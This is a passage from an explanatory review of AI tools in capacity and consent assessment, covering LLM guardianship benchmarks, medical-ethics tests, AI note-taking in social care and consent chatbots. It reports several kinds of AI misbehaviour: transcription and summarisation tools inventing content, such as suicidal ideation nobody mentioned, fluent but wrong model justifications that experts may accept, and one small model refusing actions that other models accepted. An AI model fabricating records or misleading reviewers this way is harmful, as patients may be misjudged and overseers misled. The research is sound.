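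The comparison draws on a 2023 test in which Vasiliki Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT the case of a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section that her doctor thinks she and the baby need. ChatGPT discussed the four principles in turn and didn't recommend either course. Meier found that ChatGPT repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically indicated. It also treated overriding a refusal that endangers only the patient as ethically the same as overriding one that also endangers her baby. It therefore failed to protect the competent refusal of treatment, which was also METHAD's main weakness.

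This was one case put to a model that is now several generations old, and Meier warns against assuming that later systems have the same faults. The difference in the form of the input is more lasting. The description that Rahimzadeh and colleagues used includes the woman's refusal and her insistence on a vaginal delivery, but not whether she has capacity, what she understands of the risk or whether anybody has been pressing her. A chatbot can respond at length without that information. METHAD's form at least has a box for capacity, which makes it easier to notice when that information is missing.

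In free text, a clinician could also tell a chatbot about things that a form has no room for, such as the brother's threat, and a good chatbot would treat the threat as important. But her account may include her conclusions without marking them as conclusions. If she writes "A competent patient is refusing on religious grounds", she may not realise that she has made two input judgements, that the patient is competent and that the grounds for refusal are religious.

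Meier's ideal advisor would combine a definite numerical verdict with reasons in words. Those reasons would have to reflect how it reached the verdict, which a chatbot's stated justification does not necessarily do. Meier concludes that no existing tool meets this standard, and that both kinds should be used only for teaching for now, while people make the decisions. METHAD's 75% agreement is also too low for clinical use.

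### What such a tool can still offer

The most useful part of an ethics advisor may be its questions. A tired doctor with a signed refusal in front of her may not think about internal constraints until she has to answer a question about them. A question about external constraints could make her realise that she has never spoken to the patient without his brother in the room. The questions only help if she can answer "unsure" and the program then stops, as MedEthEx can. If she has to enter a rating to continue, she will probably guess.

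A program could also show the clinician how much its advice depends on her judgement of whether the patient's refusal is autonomous, which the program cannot make itself. It could run each case twice, once for a fully autonomous refusal and once for a constrained one, and report whether the advice changes. With MedEthEx's rule, the advice would change in seven of the nine combinations, and in those cases she should spend more time with the patient before relying on it. In the other two, such as the case of the medicine for viral symptoms, further questions about his state of mind would not affect the recommendation, though she should still follow up any sign that someone is threatening him.

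Given the same answers, either program will always return the same advice, regardless of the time of day or how irritating the patient is. This consistency is of limited benefit because different clinicians may enter different answers for similar patients, and the program will then give different advice. Since the weights are fixed, these differences must come from the inputs, so a hospital could review old cases and might find that one ward rates patients who refuse treatment as less capable than another ward does.

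Finally, the clinician's answers record what she believed when she made the decision. This would help a colleague who takes over the next morning, and anyone who later has to work out whether a mistake lay in the judgement or in the advice. For both purposes, the record should also include what she asked, what the patient replied, and who else was in the room, because a score such as "+2" or "fully capable" doesn't show how she reached it.

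## AI systems that assess capacity themselves

MedEthEx and METHAD need a clinician to judge the patient's state of mind first. A language model can make that judgement itself from a description of the patient. In July 2026 Aydogan and colleagues published the most detailed test so far, which compared the judgements of three models with those of a hospital board on 234 adults whom Turkish civil courts had referred between 2018 and 2024.

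The test concerned guardianship, not consent to a single treatment such as an antibiotic. The team ran its tests between December 2025 and February 2026, and all three companies have since released newer models.

### The guardianship test

Half the people were over 74, and nearly half had dementia. A forensic physician, a psychiatrist and a neurologist assessed each person and together recommended one of five outcomes under the Turkish Civil Code:

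- Article 405: full guardianship, for people who cannot manage their affairs because of mental illness or deficiency
- Article 406: guardianship because of extravagance, addiction or a harmful way of life
- Article 408: guardianship at the person's own request, because of old age, disability, inexperience or serious illness
- Article 429: a legal adviser, whom the person must consult about matters such as loans, lawsuits and property sales
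- no guardianship

For each person, the models received a written summary, the text of the four articles and an instruction to choose one outcome and justify it briefly.

| | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome as the board (accuracy) | 82.5% | 86.3% | 79.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Same answer a month later | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| Matches where the board chose Article 405 (154 people) | 97.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
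| Matches where it chose Article 408 (27 people) | 29.6% | 29.6% | 22.2% |
| Matches where it chose Article 429 (18 people) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 16.7% |
| Matches where it chose no guardianship (34 people) | 91.2% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

All three models also matched the board on the one person it placed under Article 406. The models' differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

### What the figures measure

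Gemini's accuracy of 86.3% is less impressive given that the board recommended full guardianship for 65.8% of these people, so a program that always answered "Article 405" would have been right about two thirds of the time. Gemini's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance (about 49% here), was 0.73.

Diagnosis alone predicts most of the board's recommendations. The board chose full guardianship for 102 of the 112 people with dementia and for 23 of the 24 with moderate or severe intellectual disability. It chose a legal adviser for nine of the 12 with mild intellectual disability, and no guardianship for 24 of the 39 with no documented diagnosis. A rule that followed these patterns and assigned "Article 405" to everybody else would have matched the board in at least 183 of the 234 cases, or 78%. This calculation is not in the paper, and the rule is based on the board's own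 decisions, whereas the models saw no examples. Still, the result suggests that most of these cases needed little judgement about the individual.

Aydogan and colleagues also give a macro-F1 score for each model. An outcome's F1 score combines the share of the board's cases that the model found with the share of the model's answers that were correct. Macro-F1 averages these scores, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. ChatGPT's published score of 0.79 is hard to reconcile with the table above. A plain average over the five outcomes could not exceed 0.74, because ChatGPT found so few of the Article 408 and 429 cases. The accuracy figures are a safer guide because they follow from the results for each outcome.

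The reported AUCs for separating full guardianship from everything else were 0.86 to 0.91. But the language models gave only a category, with no probability or confidence score, so the team obtained probabilities by fitting a statistical model to the same 234 cases. The calibration results therefore describe that statistical model and do not show whether a language model can indicate which of its answers are doubtful.

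When retested a month later, the models gave the same answer to the same text in at least 94% of cases, so they also repeated most of their mistakes.

The safety flags are the least reassuring measure. Reviewers flagged an answer if it recommended full guardianship without a clear cognitive or functional justification, or did not adequately consider a less restrictive option. They flagged only four of 702 answers, even though the models gave 59 wrong answers about the 27 people under Article 408, most often recommending full guardianship. A wrong recommendation with a well-organised explanation could evidently go unflagged. The specialists rated 84.2% of the explanations as adequate, and Aydogan and colleagues warn that fluent but incorrect justifications may lead experts to accept a wrong answer.

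In a small additional study, two forensic specialists reviewed 60 of the cases, first without the models' answers and later with them. They revised their initial recommendation in 13.3% of the unassisted reviews and 6.7% of the assisted ones. The team treats the lower rate as a tentative sign of greater consistency. The specialists could also have reconsidered less because the models' answers matched their own, or because they had seen the cases before.

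### What people did before the model saw the case

The three board members had already assessed the person. Two forensic physicians then read the file separately and filled in a template covering the person's history, diagnoses, test scores, medication and main medico-legal findings. A senior colleague helped them settle any differences. The two physicians could not see the board's conclusion, and they left out phrases that would give it away, such as a statement that the person could not manage her affairs.

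These precautions were sensible, but a summary that omits the verdict can still contain most of the judgement. The paper's example is a 72-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. The forensic physician found that she had difficulty following the interview, and the psychiatrist reported "impaired insight and judgment". She scored 17 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination and 45 out of 100 on a scale of everyday activities. The model only had to match these findings to a legal category, whereas the psychiatrist had to talk to her, decide what to ask, and conclude that her answers showed impaired insight and were not merely unusual or stubborn.

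The same thing would happen with the man who refuses the antibiotic. If a summary read "oriented, can state his prognosis, poor insight into need for treatment", a model could easily conclude that he lacks capacity. But the hard question was whether his distrust of the doctors was delusional or reasonable, and whoever wrote "poor insight" had already answered it. That phrase is an input judgement, like a METHAD rating, but it isn't labelled as one.

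### Why the models missed Article 408

Article 408 applies only to people who ask for guardianship themselves. The court files did not systematically record whether the person had asked, so the summaries left this out. A model that applied the article strictly would have had no basis for choosing it.

Aydogan and colleagues conclude that neither the omission nor the models' own weaknesses fully account for the errors. They think the models also gave too much weight to diagnosis and loss of function, and too little to the person's remaining abilities and the principle of restricting people as little as possible.

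The study was not designed to separate the two causes, but its results suggest that the omission is only part of the explanation. The omission explains why a model would not choose Article 408, but not why it would choose full guardianship under Article 405, which requires mental illness or deficiency. At least 14 of the 27 people had no documented diagnosis, and if the summary gives neither a diagnosis nor a request, "no guardianship" seems the better answer. This argument is tentative because the paper does not show which of the 27 the models placed under Article 405.

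The results for Article 429 are stronger evidence because appointing a legal adviser does not require the person's request. The omission therefore cannot explain why ChatGPT and Claude each found only three of those 18 cases. Both did well when the right answer was full guardianship or no measure, and badly when it was something in between. Gemini found 14 of the 18, so not all language models share this weakness.

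Researchers could settle much of this by adding one sentence to each summary, stating whether the person had asked for guardianship, and running the cases again. The distinction matters a great deal to the people concerned, because someone who had asked for help with her affairs would instead have control of them taken from her by a court.

### Symptoms in an interview transcript

A model has to do more with a transcript than with a specialist's summary. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 108 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists in training, using three interviews in which a trained actor portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia. The models read the transcripts and rated 100 possible symptoms as present, absent or not assessable, while the clinicians watched the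 videos. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the reference ratings.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the panel on 72% of items, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians. GPT-5.1, which the team chose for closer comparison, did better than 64% of the clinicians. The team had selected the best of many models and settings using these same three interviews, which biases the result upward. The advantage over the average clinician was not statistically significant in any single interview after correction for multiple tests.

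Rating nine of the symptoms, including blunted affect and motor restlessness, requires watching the patient. GPT-5.1 rated these "not assessable" in 17 of 27 instances, whereas the clinicians' most common rating was never "not assessable". In the schizophrenia interview, GPT-5.1 got none of the nine right. The clinicians made the opposite mistake. Their most common answer was wrong on 69 items, and on 44 of these it was "present" or "absent" when the panel thought the interview did not allow a judgement.

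The model's caution could be useful in a capacity assessment, where the answer "I can't tell from this" should send the clinician back to the patient. The Turkish prompt did not allow that answer because it required one of five outcomes, so a model that lacked a decisive fact had to guess.

Lenz and colleagues tested symptoms, not capacity, and a patient with mania may still be able to make a particular decision. The obvious next step would be to have a model score a capacity interview such as the MacCAT-T, but no published study appears to have tried this. *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*, a scoping review, found the MacCAT-T in 22 articles, more than any other measure. The interview needs a trained examiner. The Maudsley panel's exercise of judging capacity from transcripts would suit such a study well. A model could judge the same transcripts, scoring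 each ability separately, and researchers could see whether it disagreed with the psychiatrists more than they disagreed with one another.

### Consent and capacity in tests of medical ethics

Several teams have tested language models on ethical cases about consent or refusal. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, including six on capacity and seven on refusal of treatment. Five physicians agreed well with one another (kappa 0.77). The models, all now several generations old, agreed poorly with the physicians' majority answer, with kappas of 0 for Gemini 1.5, 0.14 for Llama 3.1 and 0.32 for ChatGPT-4o.

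One of the cases shows how little such a test can reveal about assessing capacity. A 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses help from an ambulance crew. The pain distresses him, but he knows who and where he is. The model has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the crew should take him to hospital, with no chance to question him. A good paramedic would ask what he thinks will happen if he stays at home, and why he doesn't want to go.

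Larger tests have the same limitation. *PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,648 questions on the four principles of medical ethics. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 74.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and scored 80.7 out of 100 on open-ended cases, which an automated grader marked against points taken from expert commentaries. A model can do well on such a case by identifying the conflict between autonomy and welfare and comparing the options. That is useful, but a clinician would still have to find out whether the patient understood the choice.

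Some newer studies do not treat one answer as correct. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 physicians and 12 models 50 dilemmas, including whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will. The physicians often disagreed (kappa 0.24), and in 24 of the cases neither option received more than 70% of their votes. When asked the same question ten times, however, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians.

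Different models can disagree. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 very short dilemmas, and the models disagreed on 18 of the 33 cases involving autonomy. Much of the disagreement came from the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, which refused to endorse actions that the others accepted.

If a hospital used one model for all capacity assessments, the outcome would no longer depend on which doctor was on duty, but it would depend on which model the hospital had bought. Chandak and colleagues found that most models' priorities were within the range of those held by the physicians in their study, so the chosen model would not necessarily be extreme. But it would judge thousands of patients by a single view of how much risk a patient may take, and its consistent answers would hide disagreement among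 doctors.

### Whether the wording changes the answer

A model that gives the same answer each time it receives identical text may still give a different answer when the same patient is described differently. The evidence on this is mixed, and much of it is old.

In an example from Mugu and colleagues, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini first answered that the surgeon could proceed. ChatGPT then kept the facts the same but rewrote the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini answered no, because her guardians had to consent. The new question raised the issue of consent, which Gemini had missed the first time.

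The team raised the three models' kappas to between 0.73 and 0.82 by rewording its prompts and making other changes to them. It made these changes on the same 44 cases and stopped when it could no longer reduce disagreements, so the higher figures don't show how well the new prompts would work on a new patient. Relying on the right prompt is also a problem in practice. A doctor who thinks to ask whether her patient has the capacity to refuse has already noticed the main issue, while the doctor who most needs help may ask only whether she can start treatment.

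Models can also fail to respond when the facts do change. In a 2025 study that Mount Sinai described, researchers took the familiar case of religious parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child and changed it so that the parents had already agreed. Many models still recommended overriding a refusal that was no longer part of the case. The same error might put patients at risk if their cases resemble a textbook example, such as a Jehovah's Witness who would accept blood.

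*MedEthicEval* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), another test of older models, posed questions about unethical medical conduct in five styles. On a scale from −1 to 2, GPT-4 averaged 1.17 on questions written like an ordinary user's and 0.64 on those that invited it to justify the conduct afterwards. The questions were not exact rewordings of one another across styles, so some may have been harder.

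More recent results are somewhat better. Chandak and colleagues report that models do respond to changes in a case that bear on the values at stake. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) tested whether misleading starting points or resemblance to a stereotype would sway judgements about how much support people with these disorders need. Neither significantly shifted the models or the human experts. The models also scored higher than the experts on self-reported intellectual humility, averaging 41.4 against 29.0, but their scores were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. A model's statement that it might be mistaken is therefore little help in deciding when to trust it.

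Aydogan and colleagues did not test whether rewording the summaries would change their results, and they caution against assuming that it would not. Simple paraphrases would be a start, but a more realistic test would have a second pair of specialists write new summaries from the same files, because clinicians differ in what they notice as well as in how they phrase it. One might write that the man with the infection "calmly repeated his decision" and another that he "repeated the same phrase when questioned". Both could be accurate, but only the second suggests that he may not be reasoning.

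### An avatar in place of a psychiatrist

In all these studies, people kept the final decision or there was no real decision to make. Farrant's *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* reports that the euthanasia campaigner Philip Nitschke wants a conversational avatar to determine whether people who seek assisted suicide have capacity. The software would conduct the interview, judge the answers and decide whether the person could go ahead, without a clinician having to meet them.

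Nitschke considers psychiatrists inconsistent, and jokes that a patient who sees three of them gets four different answers. He also believes they bring preconceived ideas about suicide to the assessment, and that an adult of sound mind should not need a doctor's permission to die.

The complaint about inconsistency has some basis but is overstated. Trained interviewers at the Maudsley usually agreed when they used the same method, so better training might achieve much of the consistency he wants. An avatar might well be more consistent than psychiatrists, but that would not make its assessments right. The argument about permission also counts against his own proposal, because anyone the avatar turned down would still be refused permission, by software instead of a psychiatrist.

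Nitschke says that early versions of the software work, but that nobody has validated them independently. He says he does not know whether it is as good as a psychiatrist or whether it is biased, and for now he hopes to run it alongside psychiatric reviews. He has found no psychiatrist, he says, who thinks it is a good idea. Other critics fear that such a system would mistake distress for informed consent. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, told Euronews in 2021 that relying on opaque systems trained on past data could entrench existing biases and undermine autonomy.

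Running the avatar alongside psychiatrists would be safer than using it alone, but high agreement with them would be weak evidence that it is accurate. Suppose 95 of every 100 applicants have capacity. A program that approved everyone would agree with a perfect psychiatrist 95% of the time, yet miss all five people who lack capacity, whom the assessment is meant to protect. A useful trial would have to include many people who lack capacity and report their results separately. It would also have to be kept separate from any actual decision about dying.

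The proposal's main weakness is that it assesses only capacity and does not test for pressure from other people. An abusive husband could coach his wife before the conversation or sit just out of view during it, and the avatar could not ask anyone else about him.

### From a written case to a patient

Given specialists' written findings, a good language model usually reaches the same conclusion as they do in clear cases, so it could be useful for checking finished reports. If a psychiatrist's findings all point to preserved abilities but she concludes that the patient lacks capacity, a model might flag the mismatch. She could then correct the conclusion or add the finding that explains it.

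Assessing a patient in person requires skills that judging a written case does not. The assessor has to explain the treatment in words the patient can follow, try again when he doesn't understand, and ask unexpected questions that can reveal beliefs such as one in a magical force field. She may need to find his hearing aid or come back when the morphine has worn off. Part of her job is to help him reach the threshold for capacity, whereas in a written case his performance is already fixed. No result described here measures how well a model does any of this.

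Coercion is the largest gap, as none of these studies reports a score for detecting it. The template for the Turkish summaries had no heading for pressure from relatives, although a relative may have started some of the proceedings and could have had an interest in the person's money. The actor in the German interviews played a patient who was ill but not under threat. Chandak and colleagues used dilemmas that state the wishes of the patient or surrogate, so answering them does not require judging whether someone else is behind those wishes.

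Researchers could also use actors to test whether an AI system detects coercion. All the actors would refuse the same treatment and give the same reason. Half would be told to play a patient whose brother had threatened them with eviction, and to admit this only if the assessor saw them alone and asked what would happen at home. Researchers would count how often the system discovered the threat and how often it flagged one that did not exist. Clinicians would have to take the same test for comparison.

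## Tools that record or conduct the consent conversation

Aydogan and colleagues tested models on summaries written by specialists. In English and Scottish social care, software now often writes the first draft. The practitioner still judges capacity, but the software affects which parts of the conversation later readers see.

Magic Notes is the best-documented example. In Ken-Akparanta, *AI note-taking*, a social worker in an adults' prevention team describes recording visits on a work phone, then choosing a template, such as a Care Act or mental capacity assessment. The tool sorts the conversation into the template's sections and produces a draft for the social worker to edit.

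### From the bedside to the official record

Suppose a clinician uses a tool like this to assess the man with the infection while the brother who has threatened to evict him sits by the bed. She asks the man what will happen if he doesn't take the antibiotic. He says nothing for several seconds and looks at his brother, who answers, "He knows it could kill him." The man says, "Yeah, I know."

This invented table shows how the exchange could change on its way into the file. None of these losses is inevitable.

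| Stage | What it might contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Both voices and the silence | The look at his brother |
| Transcript | "He knows it could kill him. Yeah, I know." | The silence, and perhaps the change of speaker |
| Summary | "He is aware that the infection could be fatal without treatment." | His own words, and the fact that his brother answered first |
| Capacity form | "Able to understand the relevant information: yes" | The question that produced the answer |
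| Professional's edit | The same entry, with the drug's name corrected | Everything above, unless she remembers it and adds it |
| Official record | The edited form | The recording, once the supplier deletes it |

Recording requires permission. Staff at Newcastle City Council ask for verbal consent, and if anyone objects they stop, delete the recording and take notes by hand. In a capacity assessment, however, the person may be unable to give valid permission. Beam leaves that problem to each organisation's policy. A recording may also make people more guarded. One practitioner told Ken-Akparanta that service users had withheld information while the tool was running, although Ken-Akparanta had not experienced this. A patient who fears a relative has reason to keep quiet if he thinks the relative might hear the recording.

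Transcription software infers the most likely words from the sounds, so it tends to make hesitant speech more fluent. According to *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026), OpenAI's speech model Whisper may omit hesitations, transcribe them inconsistently or invent them. Newcastle's version of Magic Notes transcribes with Deepgram and uses Whisper as a backup.

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) tested a variant of Whisper on five-minute samples of speech from 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most were wrong words (59%) or missing words (37%), and about 30% of the omissions came where a speaker hesitated, repeated himself or broke off. In one place the software dropped 11 seconds of speech, or about 50 words. The researchers could not make out what the speaker had said in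 69 passages. The software supplied words for 57 of these and left out the other 12 without marking the gap.

About a quarter of the wrong words changed the meaning but made sense and sounded like what the speaker had said. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". In a capacity assessment, the same error could reverse a patient's statement that he had understood, and the sentence would still read normally. The software also swapped one pronoun for another 17 times in passages that were otherwise correct. If a patient said "he doesn't want it" about his brother and the software wrote "I don't want it", the transcript would lose the only sign that the objection was his brother's.

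Harrington and colleagues used good microphones and one speaker at a time. They note that such software struggles to tell speakers apart, so the brother's sentence could be recorded as the patient's.

Councils report much higher accuracy. Newcastle quotes Beam's figure of 98%, and the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* case study gives more than 96%. These figures are for a different product and were probably counted differently, so they don't contradict the 10%. Even at 98%, a conversation of 5,000 words would have about 100 errors, and the percentage doesn't show whether one of them is a missing "not". Kingston also found that conversations with little detail or poor sound gave inaccurate transcripts, which made the tool less useful for people with low verbal skills or limited mental capacity, who are often the people whose capacity is in question.

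A language model then writes the summary. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* quotes an interviewee in an Alan Turing Institute evaluation who said Magic Notes used to make "quite a bit of assumption" about people's needs or "their understanding of things". In a capacity assessment, an assumption about a person's understanding is part of the judgement. Another practitioner told Ken-Akparanta that the tool had assumed a client had no debts when the client had clearly disclosed financial difficulties.

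Summaries may also differ by sex. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that words such as "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in AI descriptions of men than of women, and that similar needs in women were more likely to be left out or described in less serious terms. A summary with that bias could make a woman seem more capable than she is.

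The template determines which headings the software has to fill. Heidi's form covers the impairment, each part of the legal test and the steps taken to help the person decide. According to the Magic Notes help pages, the company's prompt engineers design a template with a lead practitioner and sometimes ask one or two others to try it on real work. This process may be enough to find a badly worded heading, but it is unlikely to show how often the software fills in a heading for something the conversation never covered.

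Beam's templates for best-interests and deprivation-of-liberty assessments belong to a module that combines sources such as recordings, emails, handwritten notes and earlier Magic Notes into one report. The report can include evidence that one interview would miss, such as a nurse's note that the patient said the opposite last week. It can also repeat an unsupported sentence from an old summary, which will then look like a second piece of evidence.

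In Newcastle, the practitioner must check the transcript and correct any errors before pasting the text into the council's case system. Beam deletes its copy of the recording within 120 days. If the patient's daughter challenges the assessment a year later, the case notes may be the only record left, and nobody can check how long the patient paused before answering. Keeping the audio of disputed assessments for longer would solve this, but would give the patient less privacy.

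### What practitioners gain

The Turing evaluation covered Swindon, Barnet and Camden between April and September 2024. Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov analysed usage data and feedback from 91 staff and interviewed 11 of them. Social Care Today's *AI is allowing social workers to escape from behind the desk* adds that the data came from more than 900 recordings. Staff rated the tool 4.26 out of 5 on average. In Swindon, time spent on follow-up case notes fell from four hours to an hour and a half. A social worker with ADHD, dyslexia and arthritis said dictating to the tool at least halved the time an assessment took.

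Beam commissioned this research, but later accounts from people independent of the company are similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, for its 2026 report *Scribe and Prejudice*. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, said in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that some interviewees had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved only two or three minutes here and there. Some were working normal hours for the first time in years. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one interviewee who told the institute, "I can't imagine doing my job without it."

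At the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council, described a pilot in the council's adult protection team, where staff saved up to nine hours a week. He has since had 1,100 staff trained. Using the tool is optional, and about 300 use it regularly. Staff also told him that they felt more present in conversations.

For capacity and coercion, that last benefit may matter most. A clinician who is watching the man instead of writing can see him look at his brother, and can then ask the brother to leave. The tool might therefore improve her judgement but leave later readers a poorer record of what she based it on, unless she adds what she saw.

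The time savings are harder to interpret. The average Care Act assessment conversation in Swindon also became shorter, falling from 90 minutes to 35. That is welcome if the other 55 minutes were spent writing. But if they included the time a confused person needs to explain what worries him, the loss would outweigh the time saved in a capacity assessment.

The alternative to an AI draft is often a poor handwritten note. In the English hospital records described earlier, clinicians seldom documented the legal criteria for capacity, and a template would at least remind them of these. Parker (2026), an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, accepts in *Scribe and prejudice?* that AI notes may be as good as those a stretched social worker writes, or better. Neither institute's study settles this, because neither compared the two kinds of note against a recording of the same conversation.

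### Invented content and uneven checking

The most serious error in the Ada Lovelace study was a draft record that described suicidal ideation in someone who had never mentioned it. The social worker noticed the error and removed it. If the same false statement had appeared in the notes of the man refusing his antibiotic, a colleague might have taken his refusal for a symptom of depression and doubted his capacity. An invented sentence saying that he understood the decision could instead lead a colleague to assume he had capacity, and would be harder to notice because it would look routine.

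Interviewees varied widely in how thoroughly they checked their drafts. Some went through every line, and a few of these saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes and then pasted the text into the council's system. Nobody reported leaving errors in their own records, but some had seen apparent AI errors in colleagues' work. The study cannot show how common such errors are. Bruff said that councils mostly evaluate these tools for efficiency, so there is little evidence on the quality of the records.

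Councils also disagree about whether the tools belong in capacity assessments. CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation that summarised the report, says some councils bar them from statutory assessments, capacity decisions and safeguarding. Others allow them in statutory work if the person consents and the social worker reviews the output. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) still lists the question as unresolved after discussions with suppliers and councils in July and August. Participants worried about unclear boundaries between what the person said, what the software inferred and what the practitioner concluded.

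A ban would avoid the new errors but also lose the recording, which could be valuable evidence in a disputed case. A better rule would allow recording and transcription but require the assessor, rather than the software, to write the findings on capacity. Some social workers already record the conversation with these tools and then write their own reports. The transcript could still contain errors under this rule.

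### When a tidy record hides a thin assessment

Suppose one clinician asks the man, "You know this could kill you, don't you?" and he says yes. Another spends half an hour with him alone, asks him to explain the choice in his own words, and comes back the next morning. If they write their own notes, the first clinician will usually write a line or two and the second a page, so a reviewer can guess that the first asked very little. A language model can turn either conversation into a full form with a sentence under every heading, and the reviewer loses that clue.

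The evidence for this effect is indirect. Lacey's participants worried about fluent drafts that contain omissions. In the Turkish guardianship study, reviewers flagged only four of 702 model answers as unsafe, although many more were wrong, so the answers' good organisation may have hidden some mistakes.

Experts in the Maudsley study agreed more when they had a short written summary as well as a transcript. The summaries added facts about the patient's history that the transcript lacked. The greater agreement does not show that summaries make judgements more accurate, because a summary could also increase agreement by leading every reader to the same wrong conclusion.

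Researchers could test whether the tidy format of an AI-written form makes reviewers more likely to miss gaps in an assessment. They could record several assessments with actors, leaving out a necessary step in half of them, such as asking whether the patient believes the information applies to him. Each reviewer would see only the AI-written form, the clinician's own notes or the recording, and would judge whether the assessment was adequate.

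A template could make gaps visible. Under each part of the test, it could show the question the clinician asked, the patient's exact answer and who else was in the room, and stay blank where she had asked nothing. Beam's feature that adds references throughout a summary would help with the question and answer. A blank box would look worse than a fluent sentence, but it would show the clinician what she still had to ask.

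### Chatbots that explain treatment and ask for consent

When a tool conducts the consent conversation itself, the clinician may never hear it. In *Consent-GPT* (2023), Jemima Allen and colleagues proposed such a tool for surgery. They point out that surgeons already delegate much of the consent process to junior doctors, who often lack the time and knowledge to do it well. A chatbot based on a language model could give patients better access to information about the procedure. Allen and colleagues conclude that, at least in some situations, the benefits could far outweigh those of current practice.

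Surgeons often leave the consent conversation to junior doctors already, so the comparison is fair and answers the simplest objection to a chatbot, that the surgeon wasn't there. A chatbot also has time for more questions, and some patients will ask it things they would be embarrassed to ask a doctor. But a surgeon can later ask a junior doctor whether the patient seemed frightened or whether his wife did all the talking, and the doctor may have noticed without being told to look, whereas a text chatbot has only what somebody typed.

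How much she can vouch for therefore depends on the condition for consent. A log is excellent evidence of what the chatbot told the patient, probably better than anyone's memory. It is weaker evidence that he understood, because he could have copied his answers from the explanation on the screen or had his daughter type them. It may show almost nothing about pressure. If he used the chatbot at home, his brother could have been sitting beside him and could have answered even a question such as "Are you alone?" for him.

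The log may still contain questions worth following up. If a patient asks twice whether her husband will find out, or what the operation will cost her family, the surgeon has a reason to ask her about it. But the surgeon has to read the log to find such a question, and a summary might omit it as irrelevant to the operation.

The safest arrangement is for the chatbot to explain the operation and a clinician to confirm consent. The patient would take as long as he liked with the chatbot. A clinician would then see him alone, ask him to describe the operation and its main risk in his own words, and ask how he came to his decision. This conversation could be shorter than current consent conversations because he would already know the facts. If the hospital skipped it to save time, the surgeon would be relying on consent without anyone having checked that the patient gave it freely.

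Trials should measure the same things. Researchers could randomly assign patients to a chatbot followed by this short meeting or to ordinary consent with a junior doctor. Assessors who did not know the patients' groups would then interview each patient alone about the operation and the reasons for the decision. High satisfaction scores would not be enough, because patients can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood.

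Translation is a more modest use that could help with coercion. Beam sells a live translation tool, Interpret, which staff could use to talk to a woman without her husband interpreting, so he would not control what she and the staff hear from each other. But a clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language cannot notice a mistranslation, so a professional interpreter is still better when one is available. Beam's 12-week pilots include an evaluation of translation quality.

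### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Every council relies on human review as a safeguard, and it has been tested more directly than the others. In a pilot study described by Harrington and colleagues, reviewers with good audio did not consistently find the errors in automatic transcripts. Fewer than half corrected the wrong place names and pronouns. Trained phoneticians also missed errors in the early rounds of work on the team's own reference transcripts. One likely reason is priming, in which people who have read a transcript tend to hear what it leads them to expect. Review will catch some errors, but the tests so far give no reason to think it catches nearly all of them.

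Review also reassures the public. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, gave English carers different descriptions of a care assessment. Approval fell sharply when the description did not mention anyone checking the AI summary. When it did mention a check, carers rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes on transparency, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. The experiment measured attitudes to a described check, so it cannot show whether a real one works.

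Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* found similar support among 101 members of the public and 36 people receiving social care. After discussions, 83% of the public group and 75% of those receiving care felt positive about Magic Notes. Participants feared that social workers would become complacent about checking and had reservations about using the tool with victims of abuse.

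Most other safeguards are still recommendations or local rules, with no published test of whether they reduce errors. Nesta's participants wanted managers to do spot checks, and Dumfries and Galloway already has first-line managers review records. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI-written records to be easy to identify. The service users in Nesta's groups asked to review their own summaries. This seems especially promising for capacity assessments, because a patient may notice at once that the summary attributes his brother's words to him. He should read the summary alone, and someone with poor memory or understanding may not be able to correct it.

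The research on priming suggests another precaution. Before opening the draft, the clinician could write down her judgement, the two or three answers that led to it, and anything she noticed about the other people in the room. This would take a few minutes, and she could then check the draft against her own account. Researchers could test whether it helps by having half of a group of clinicians write these notes before the whole group reviews a draft with known errors.

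## When a clinician should defer to a tool or overrule it

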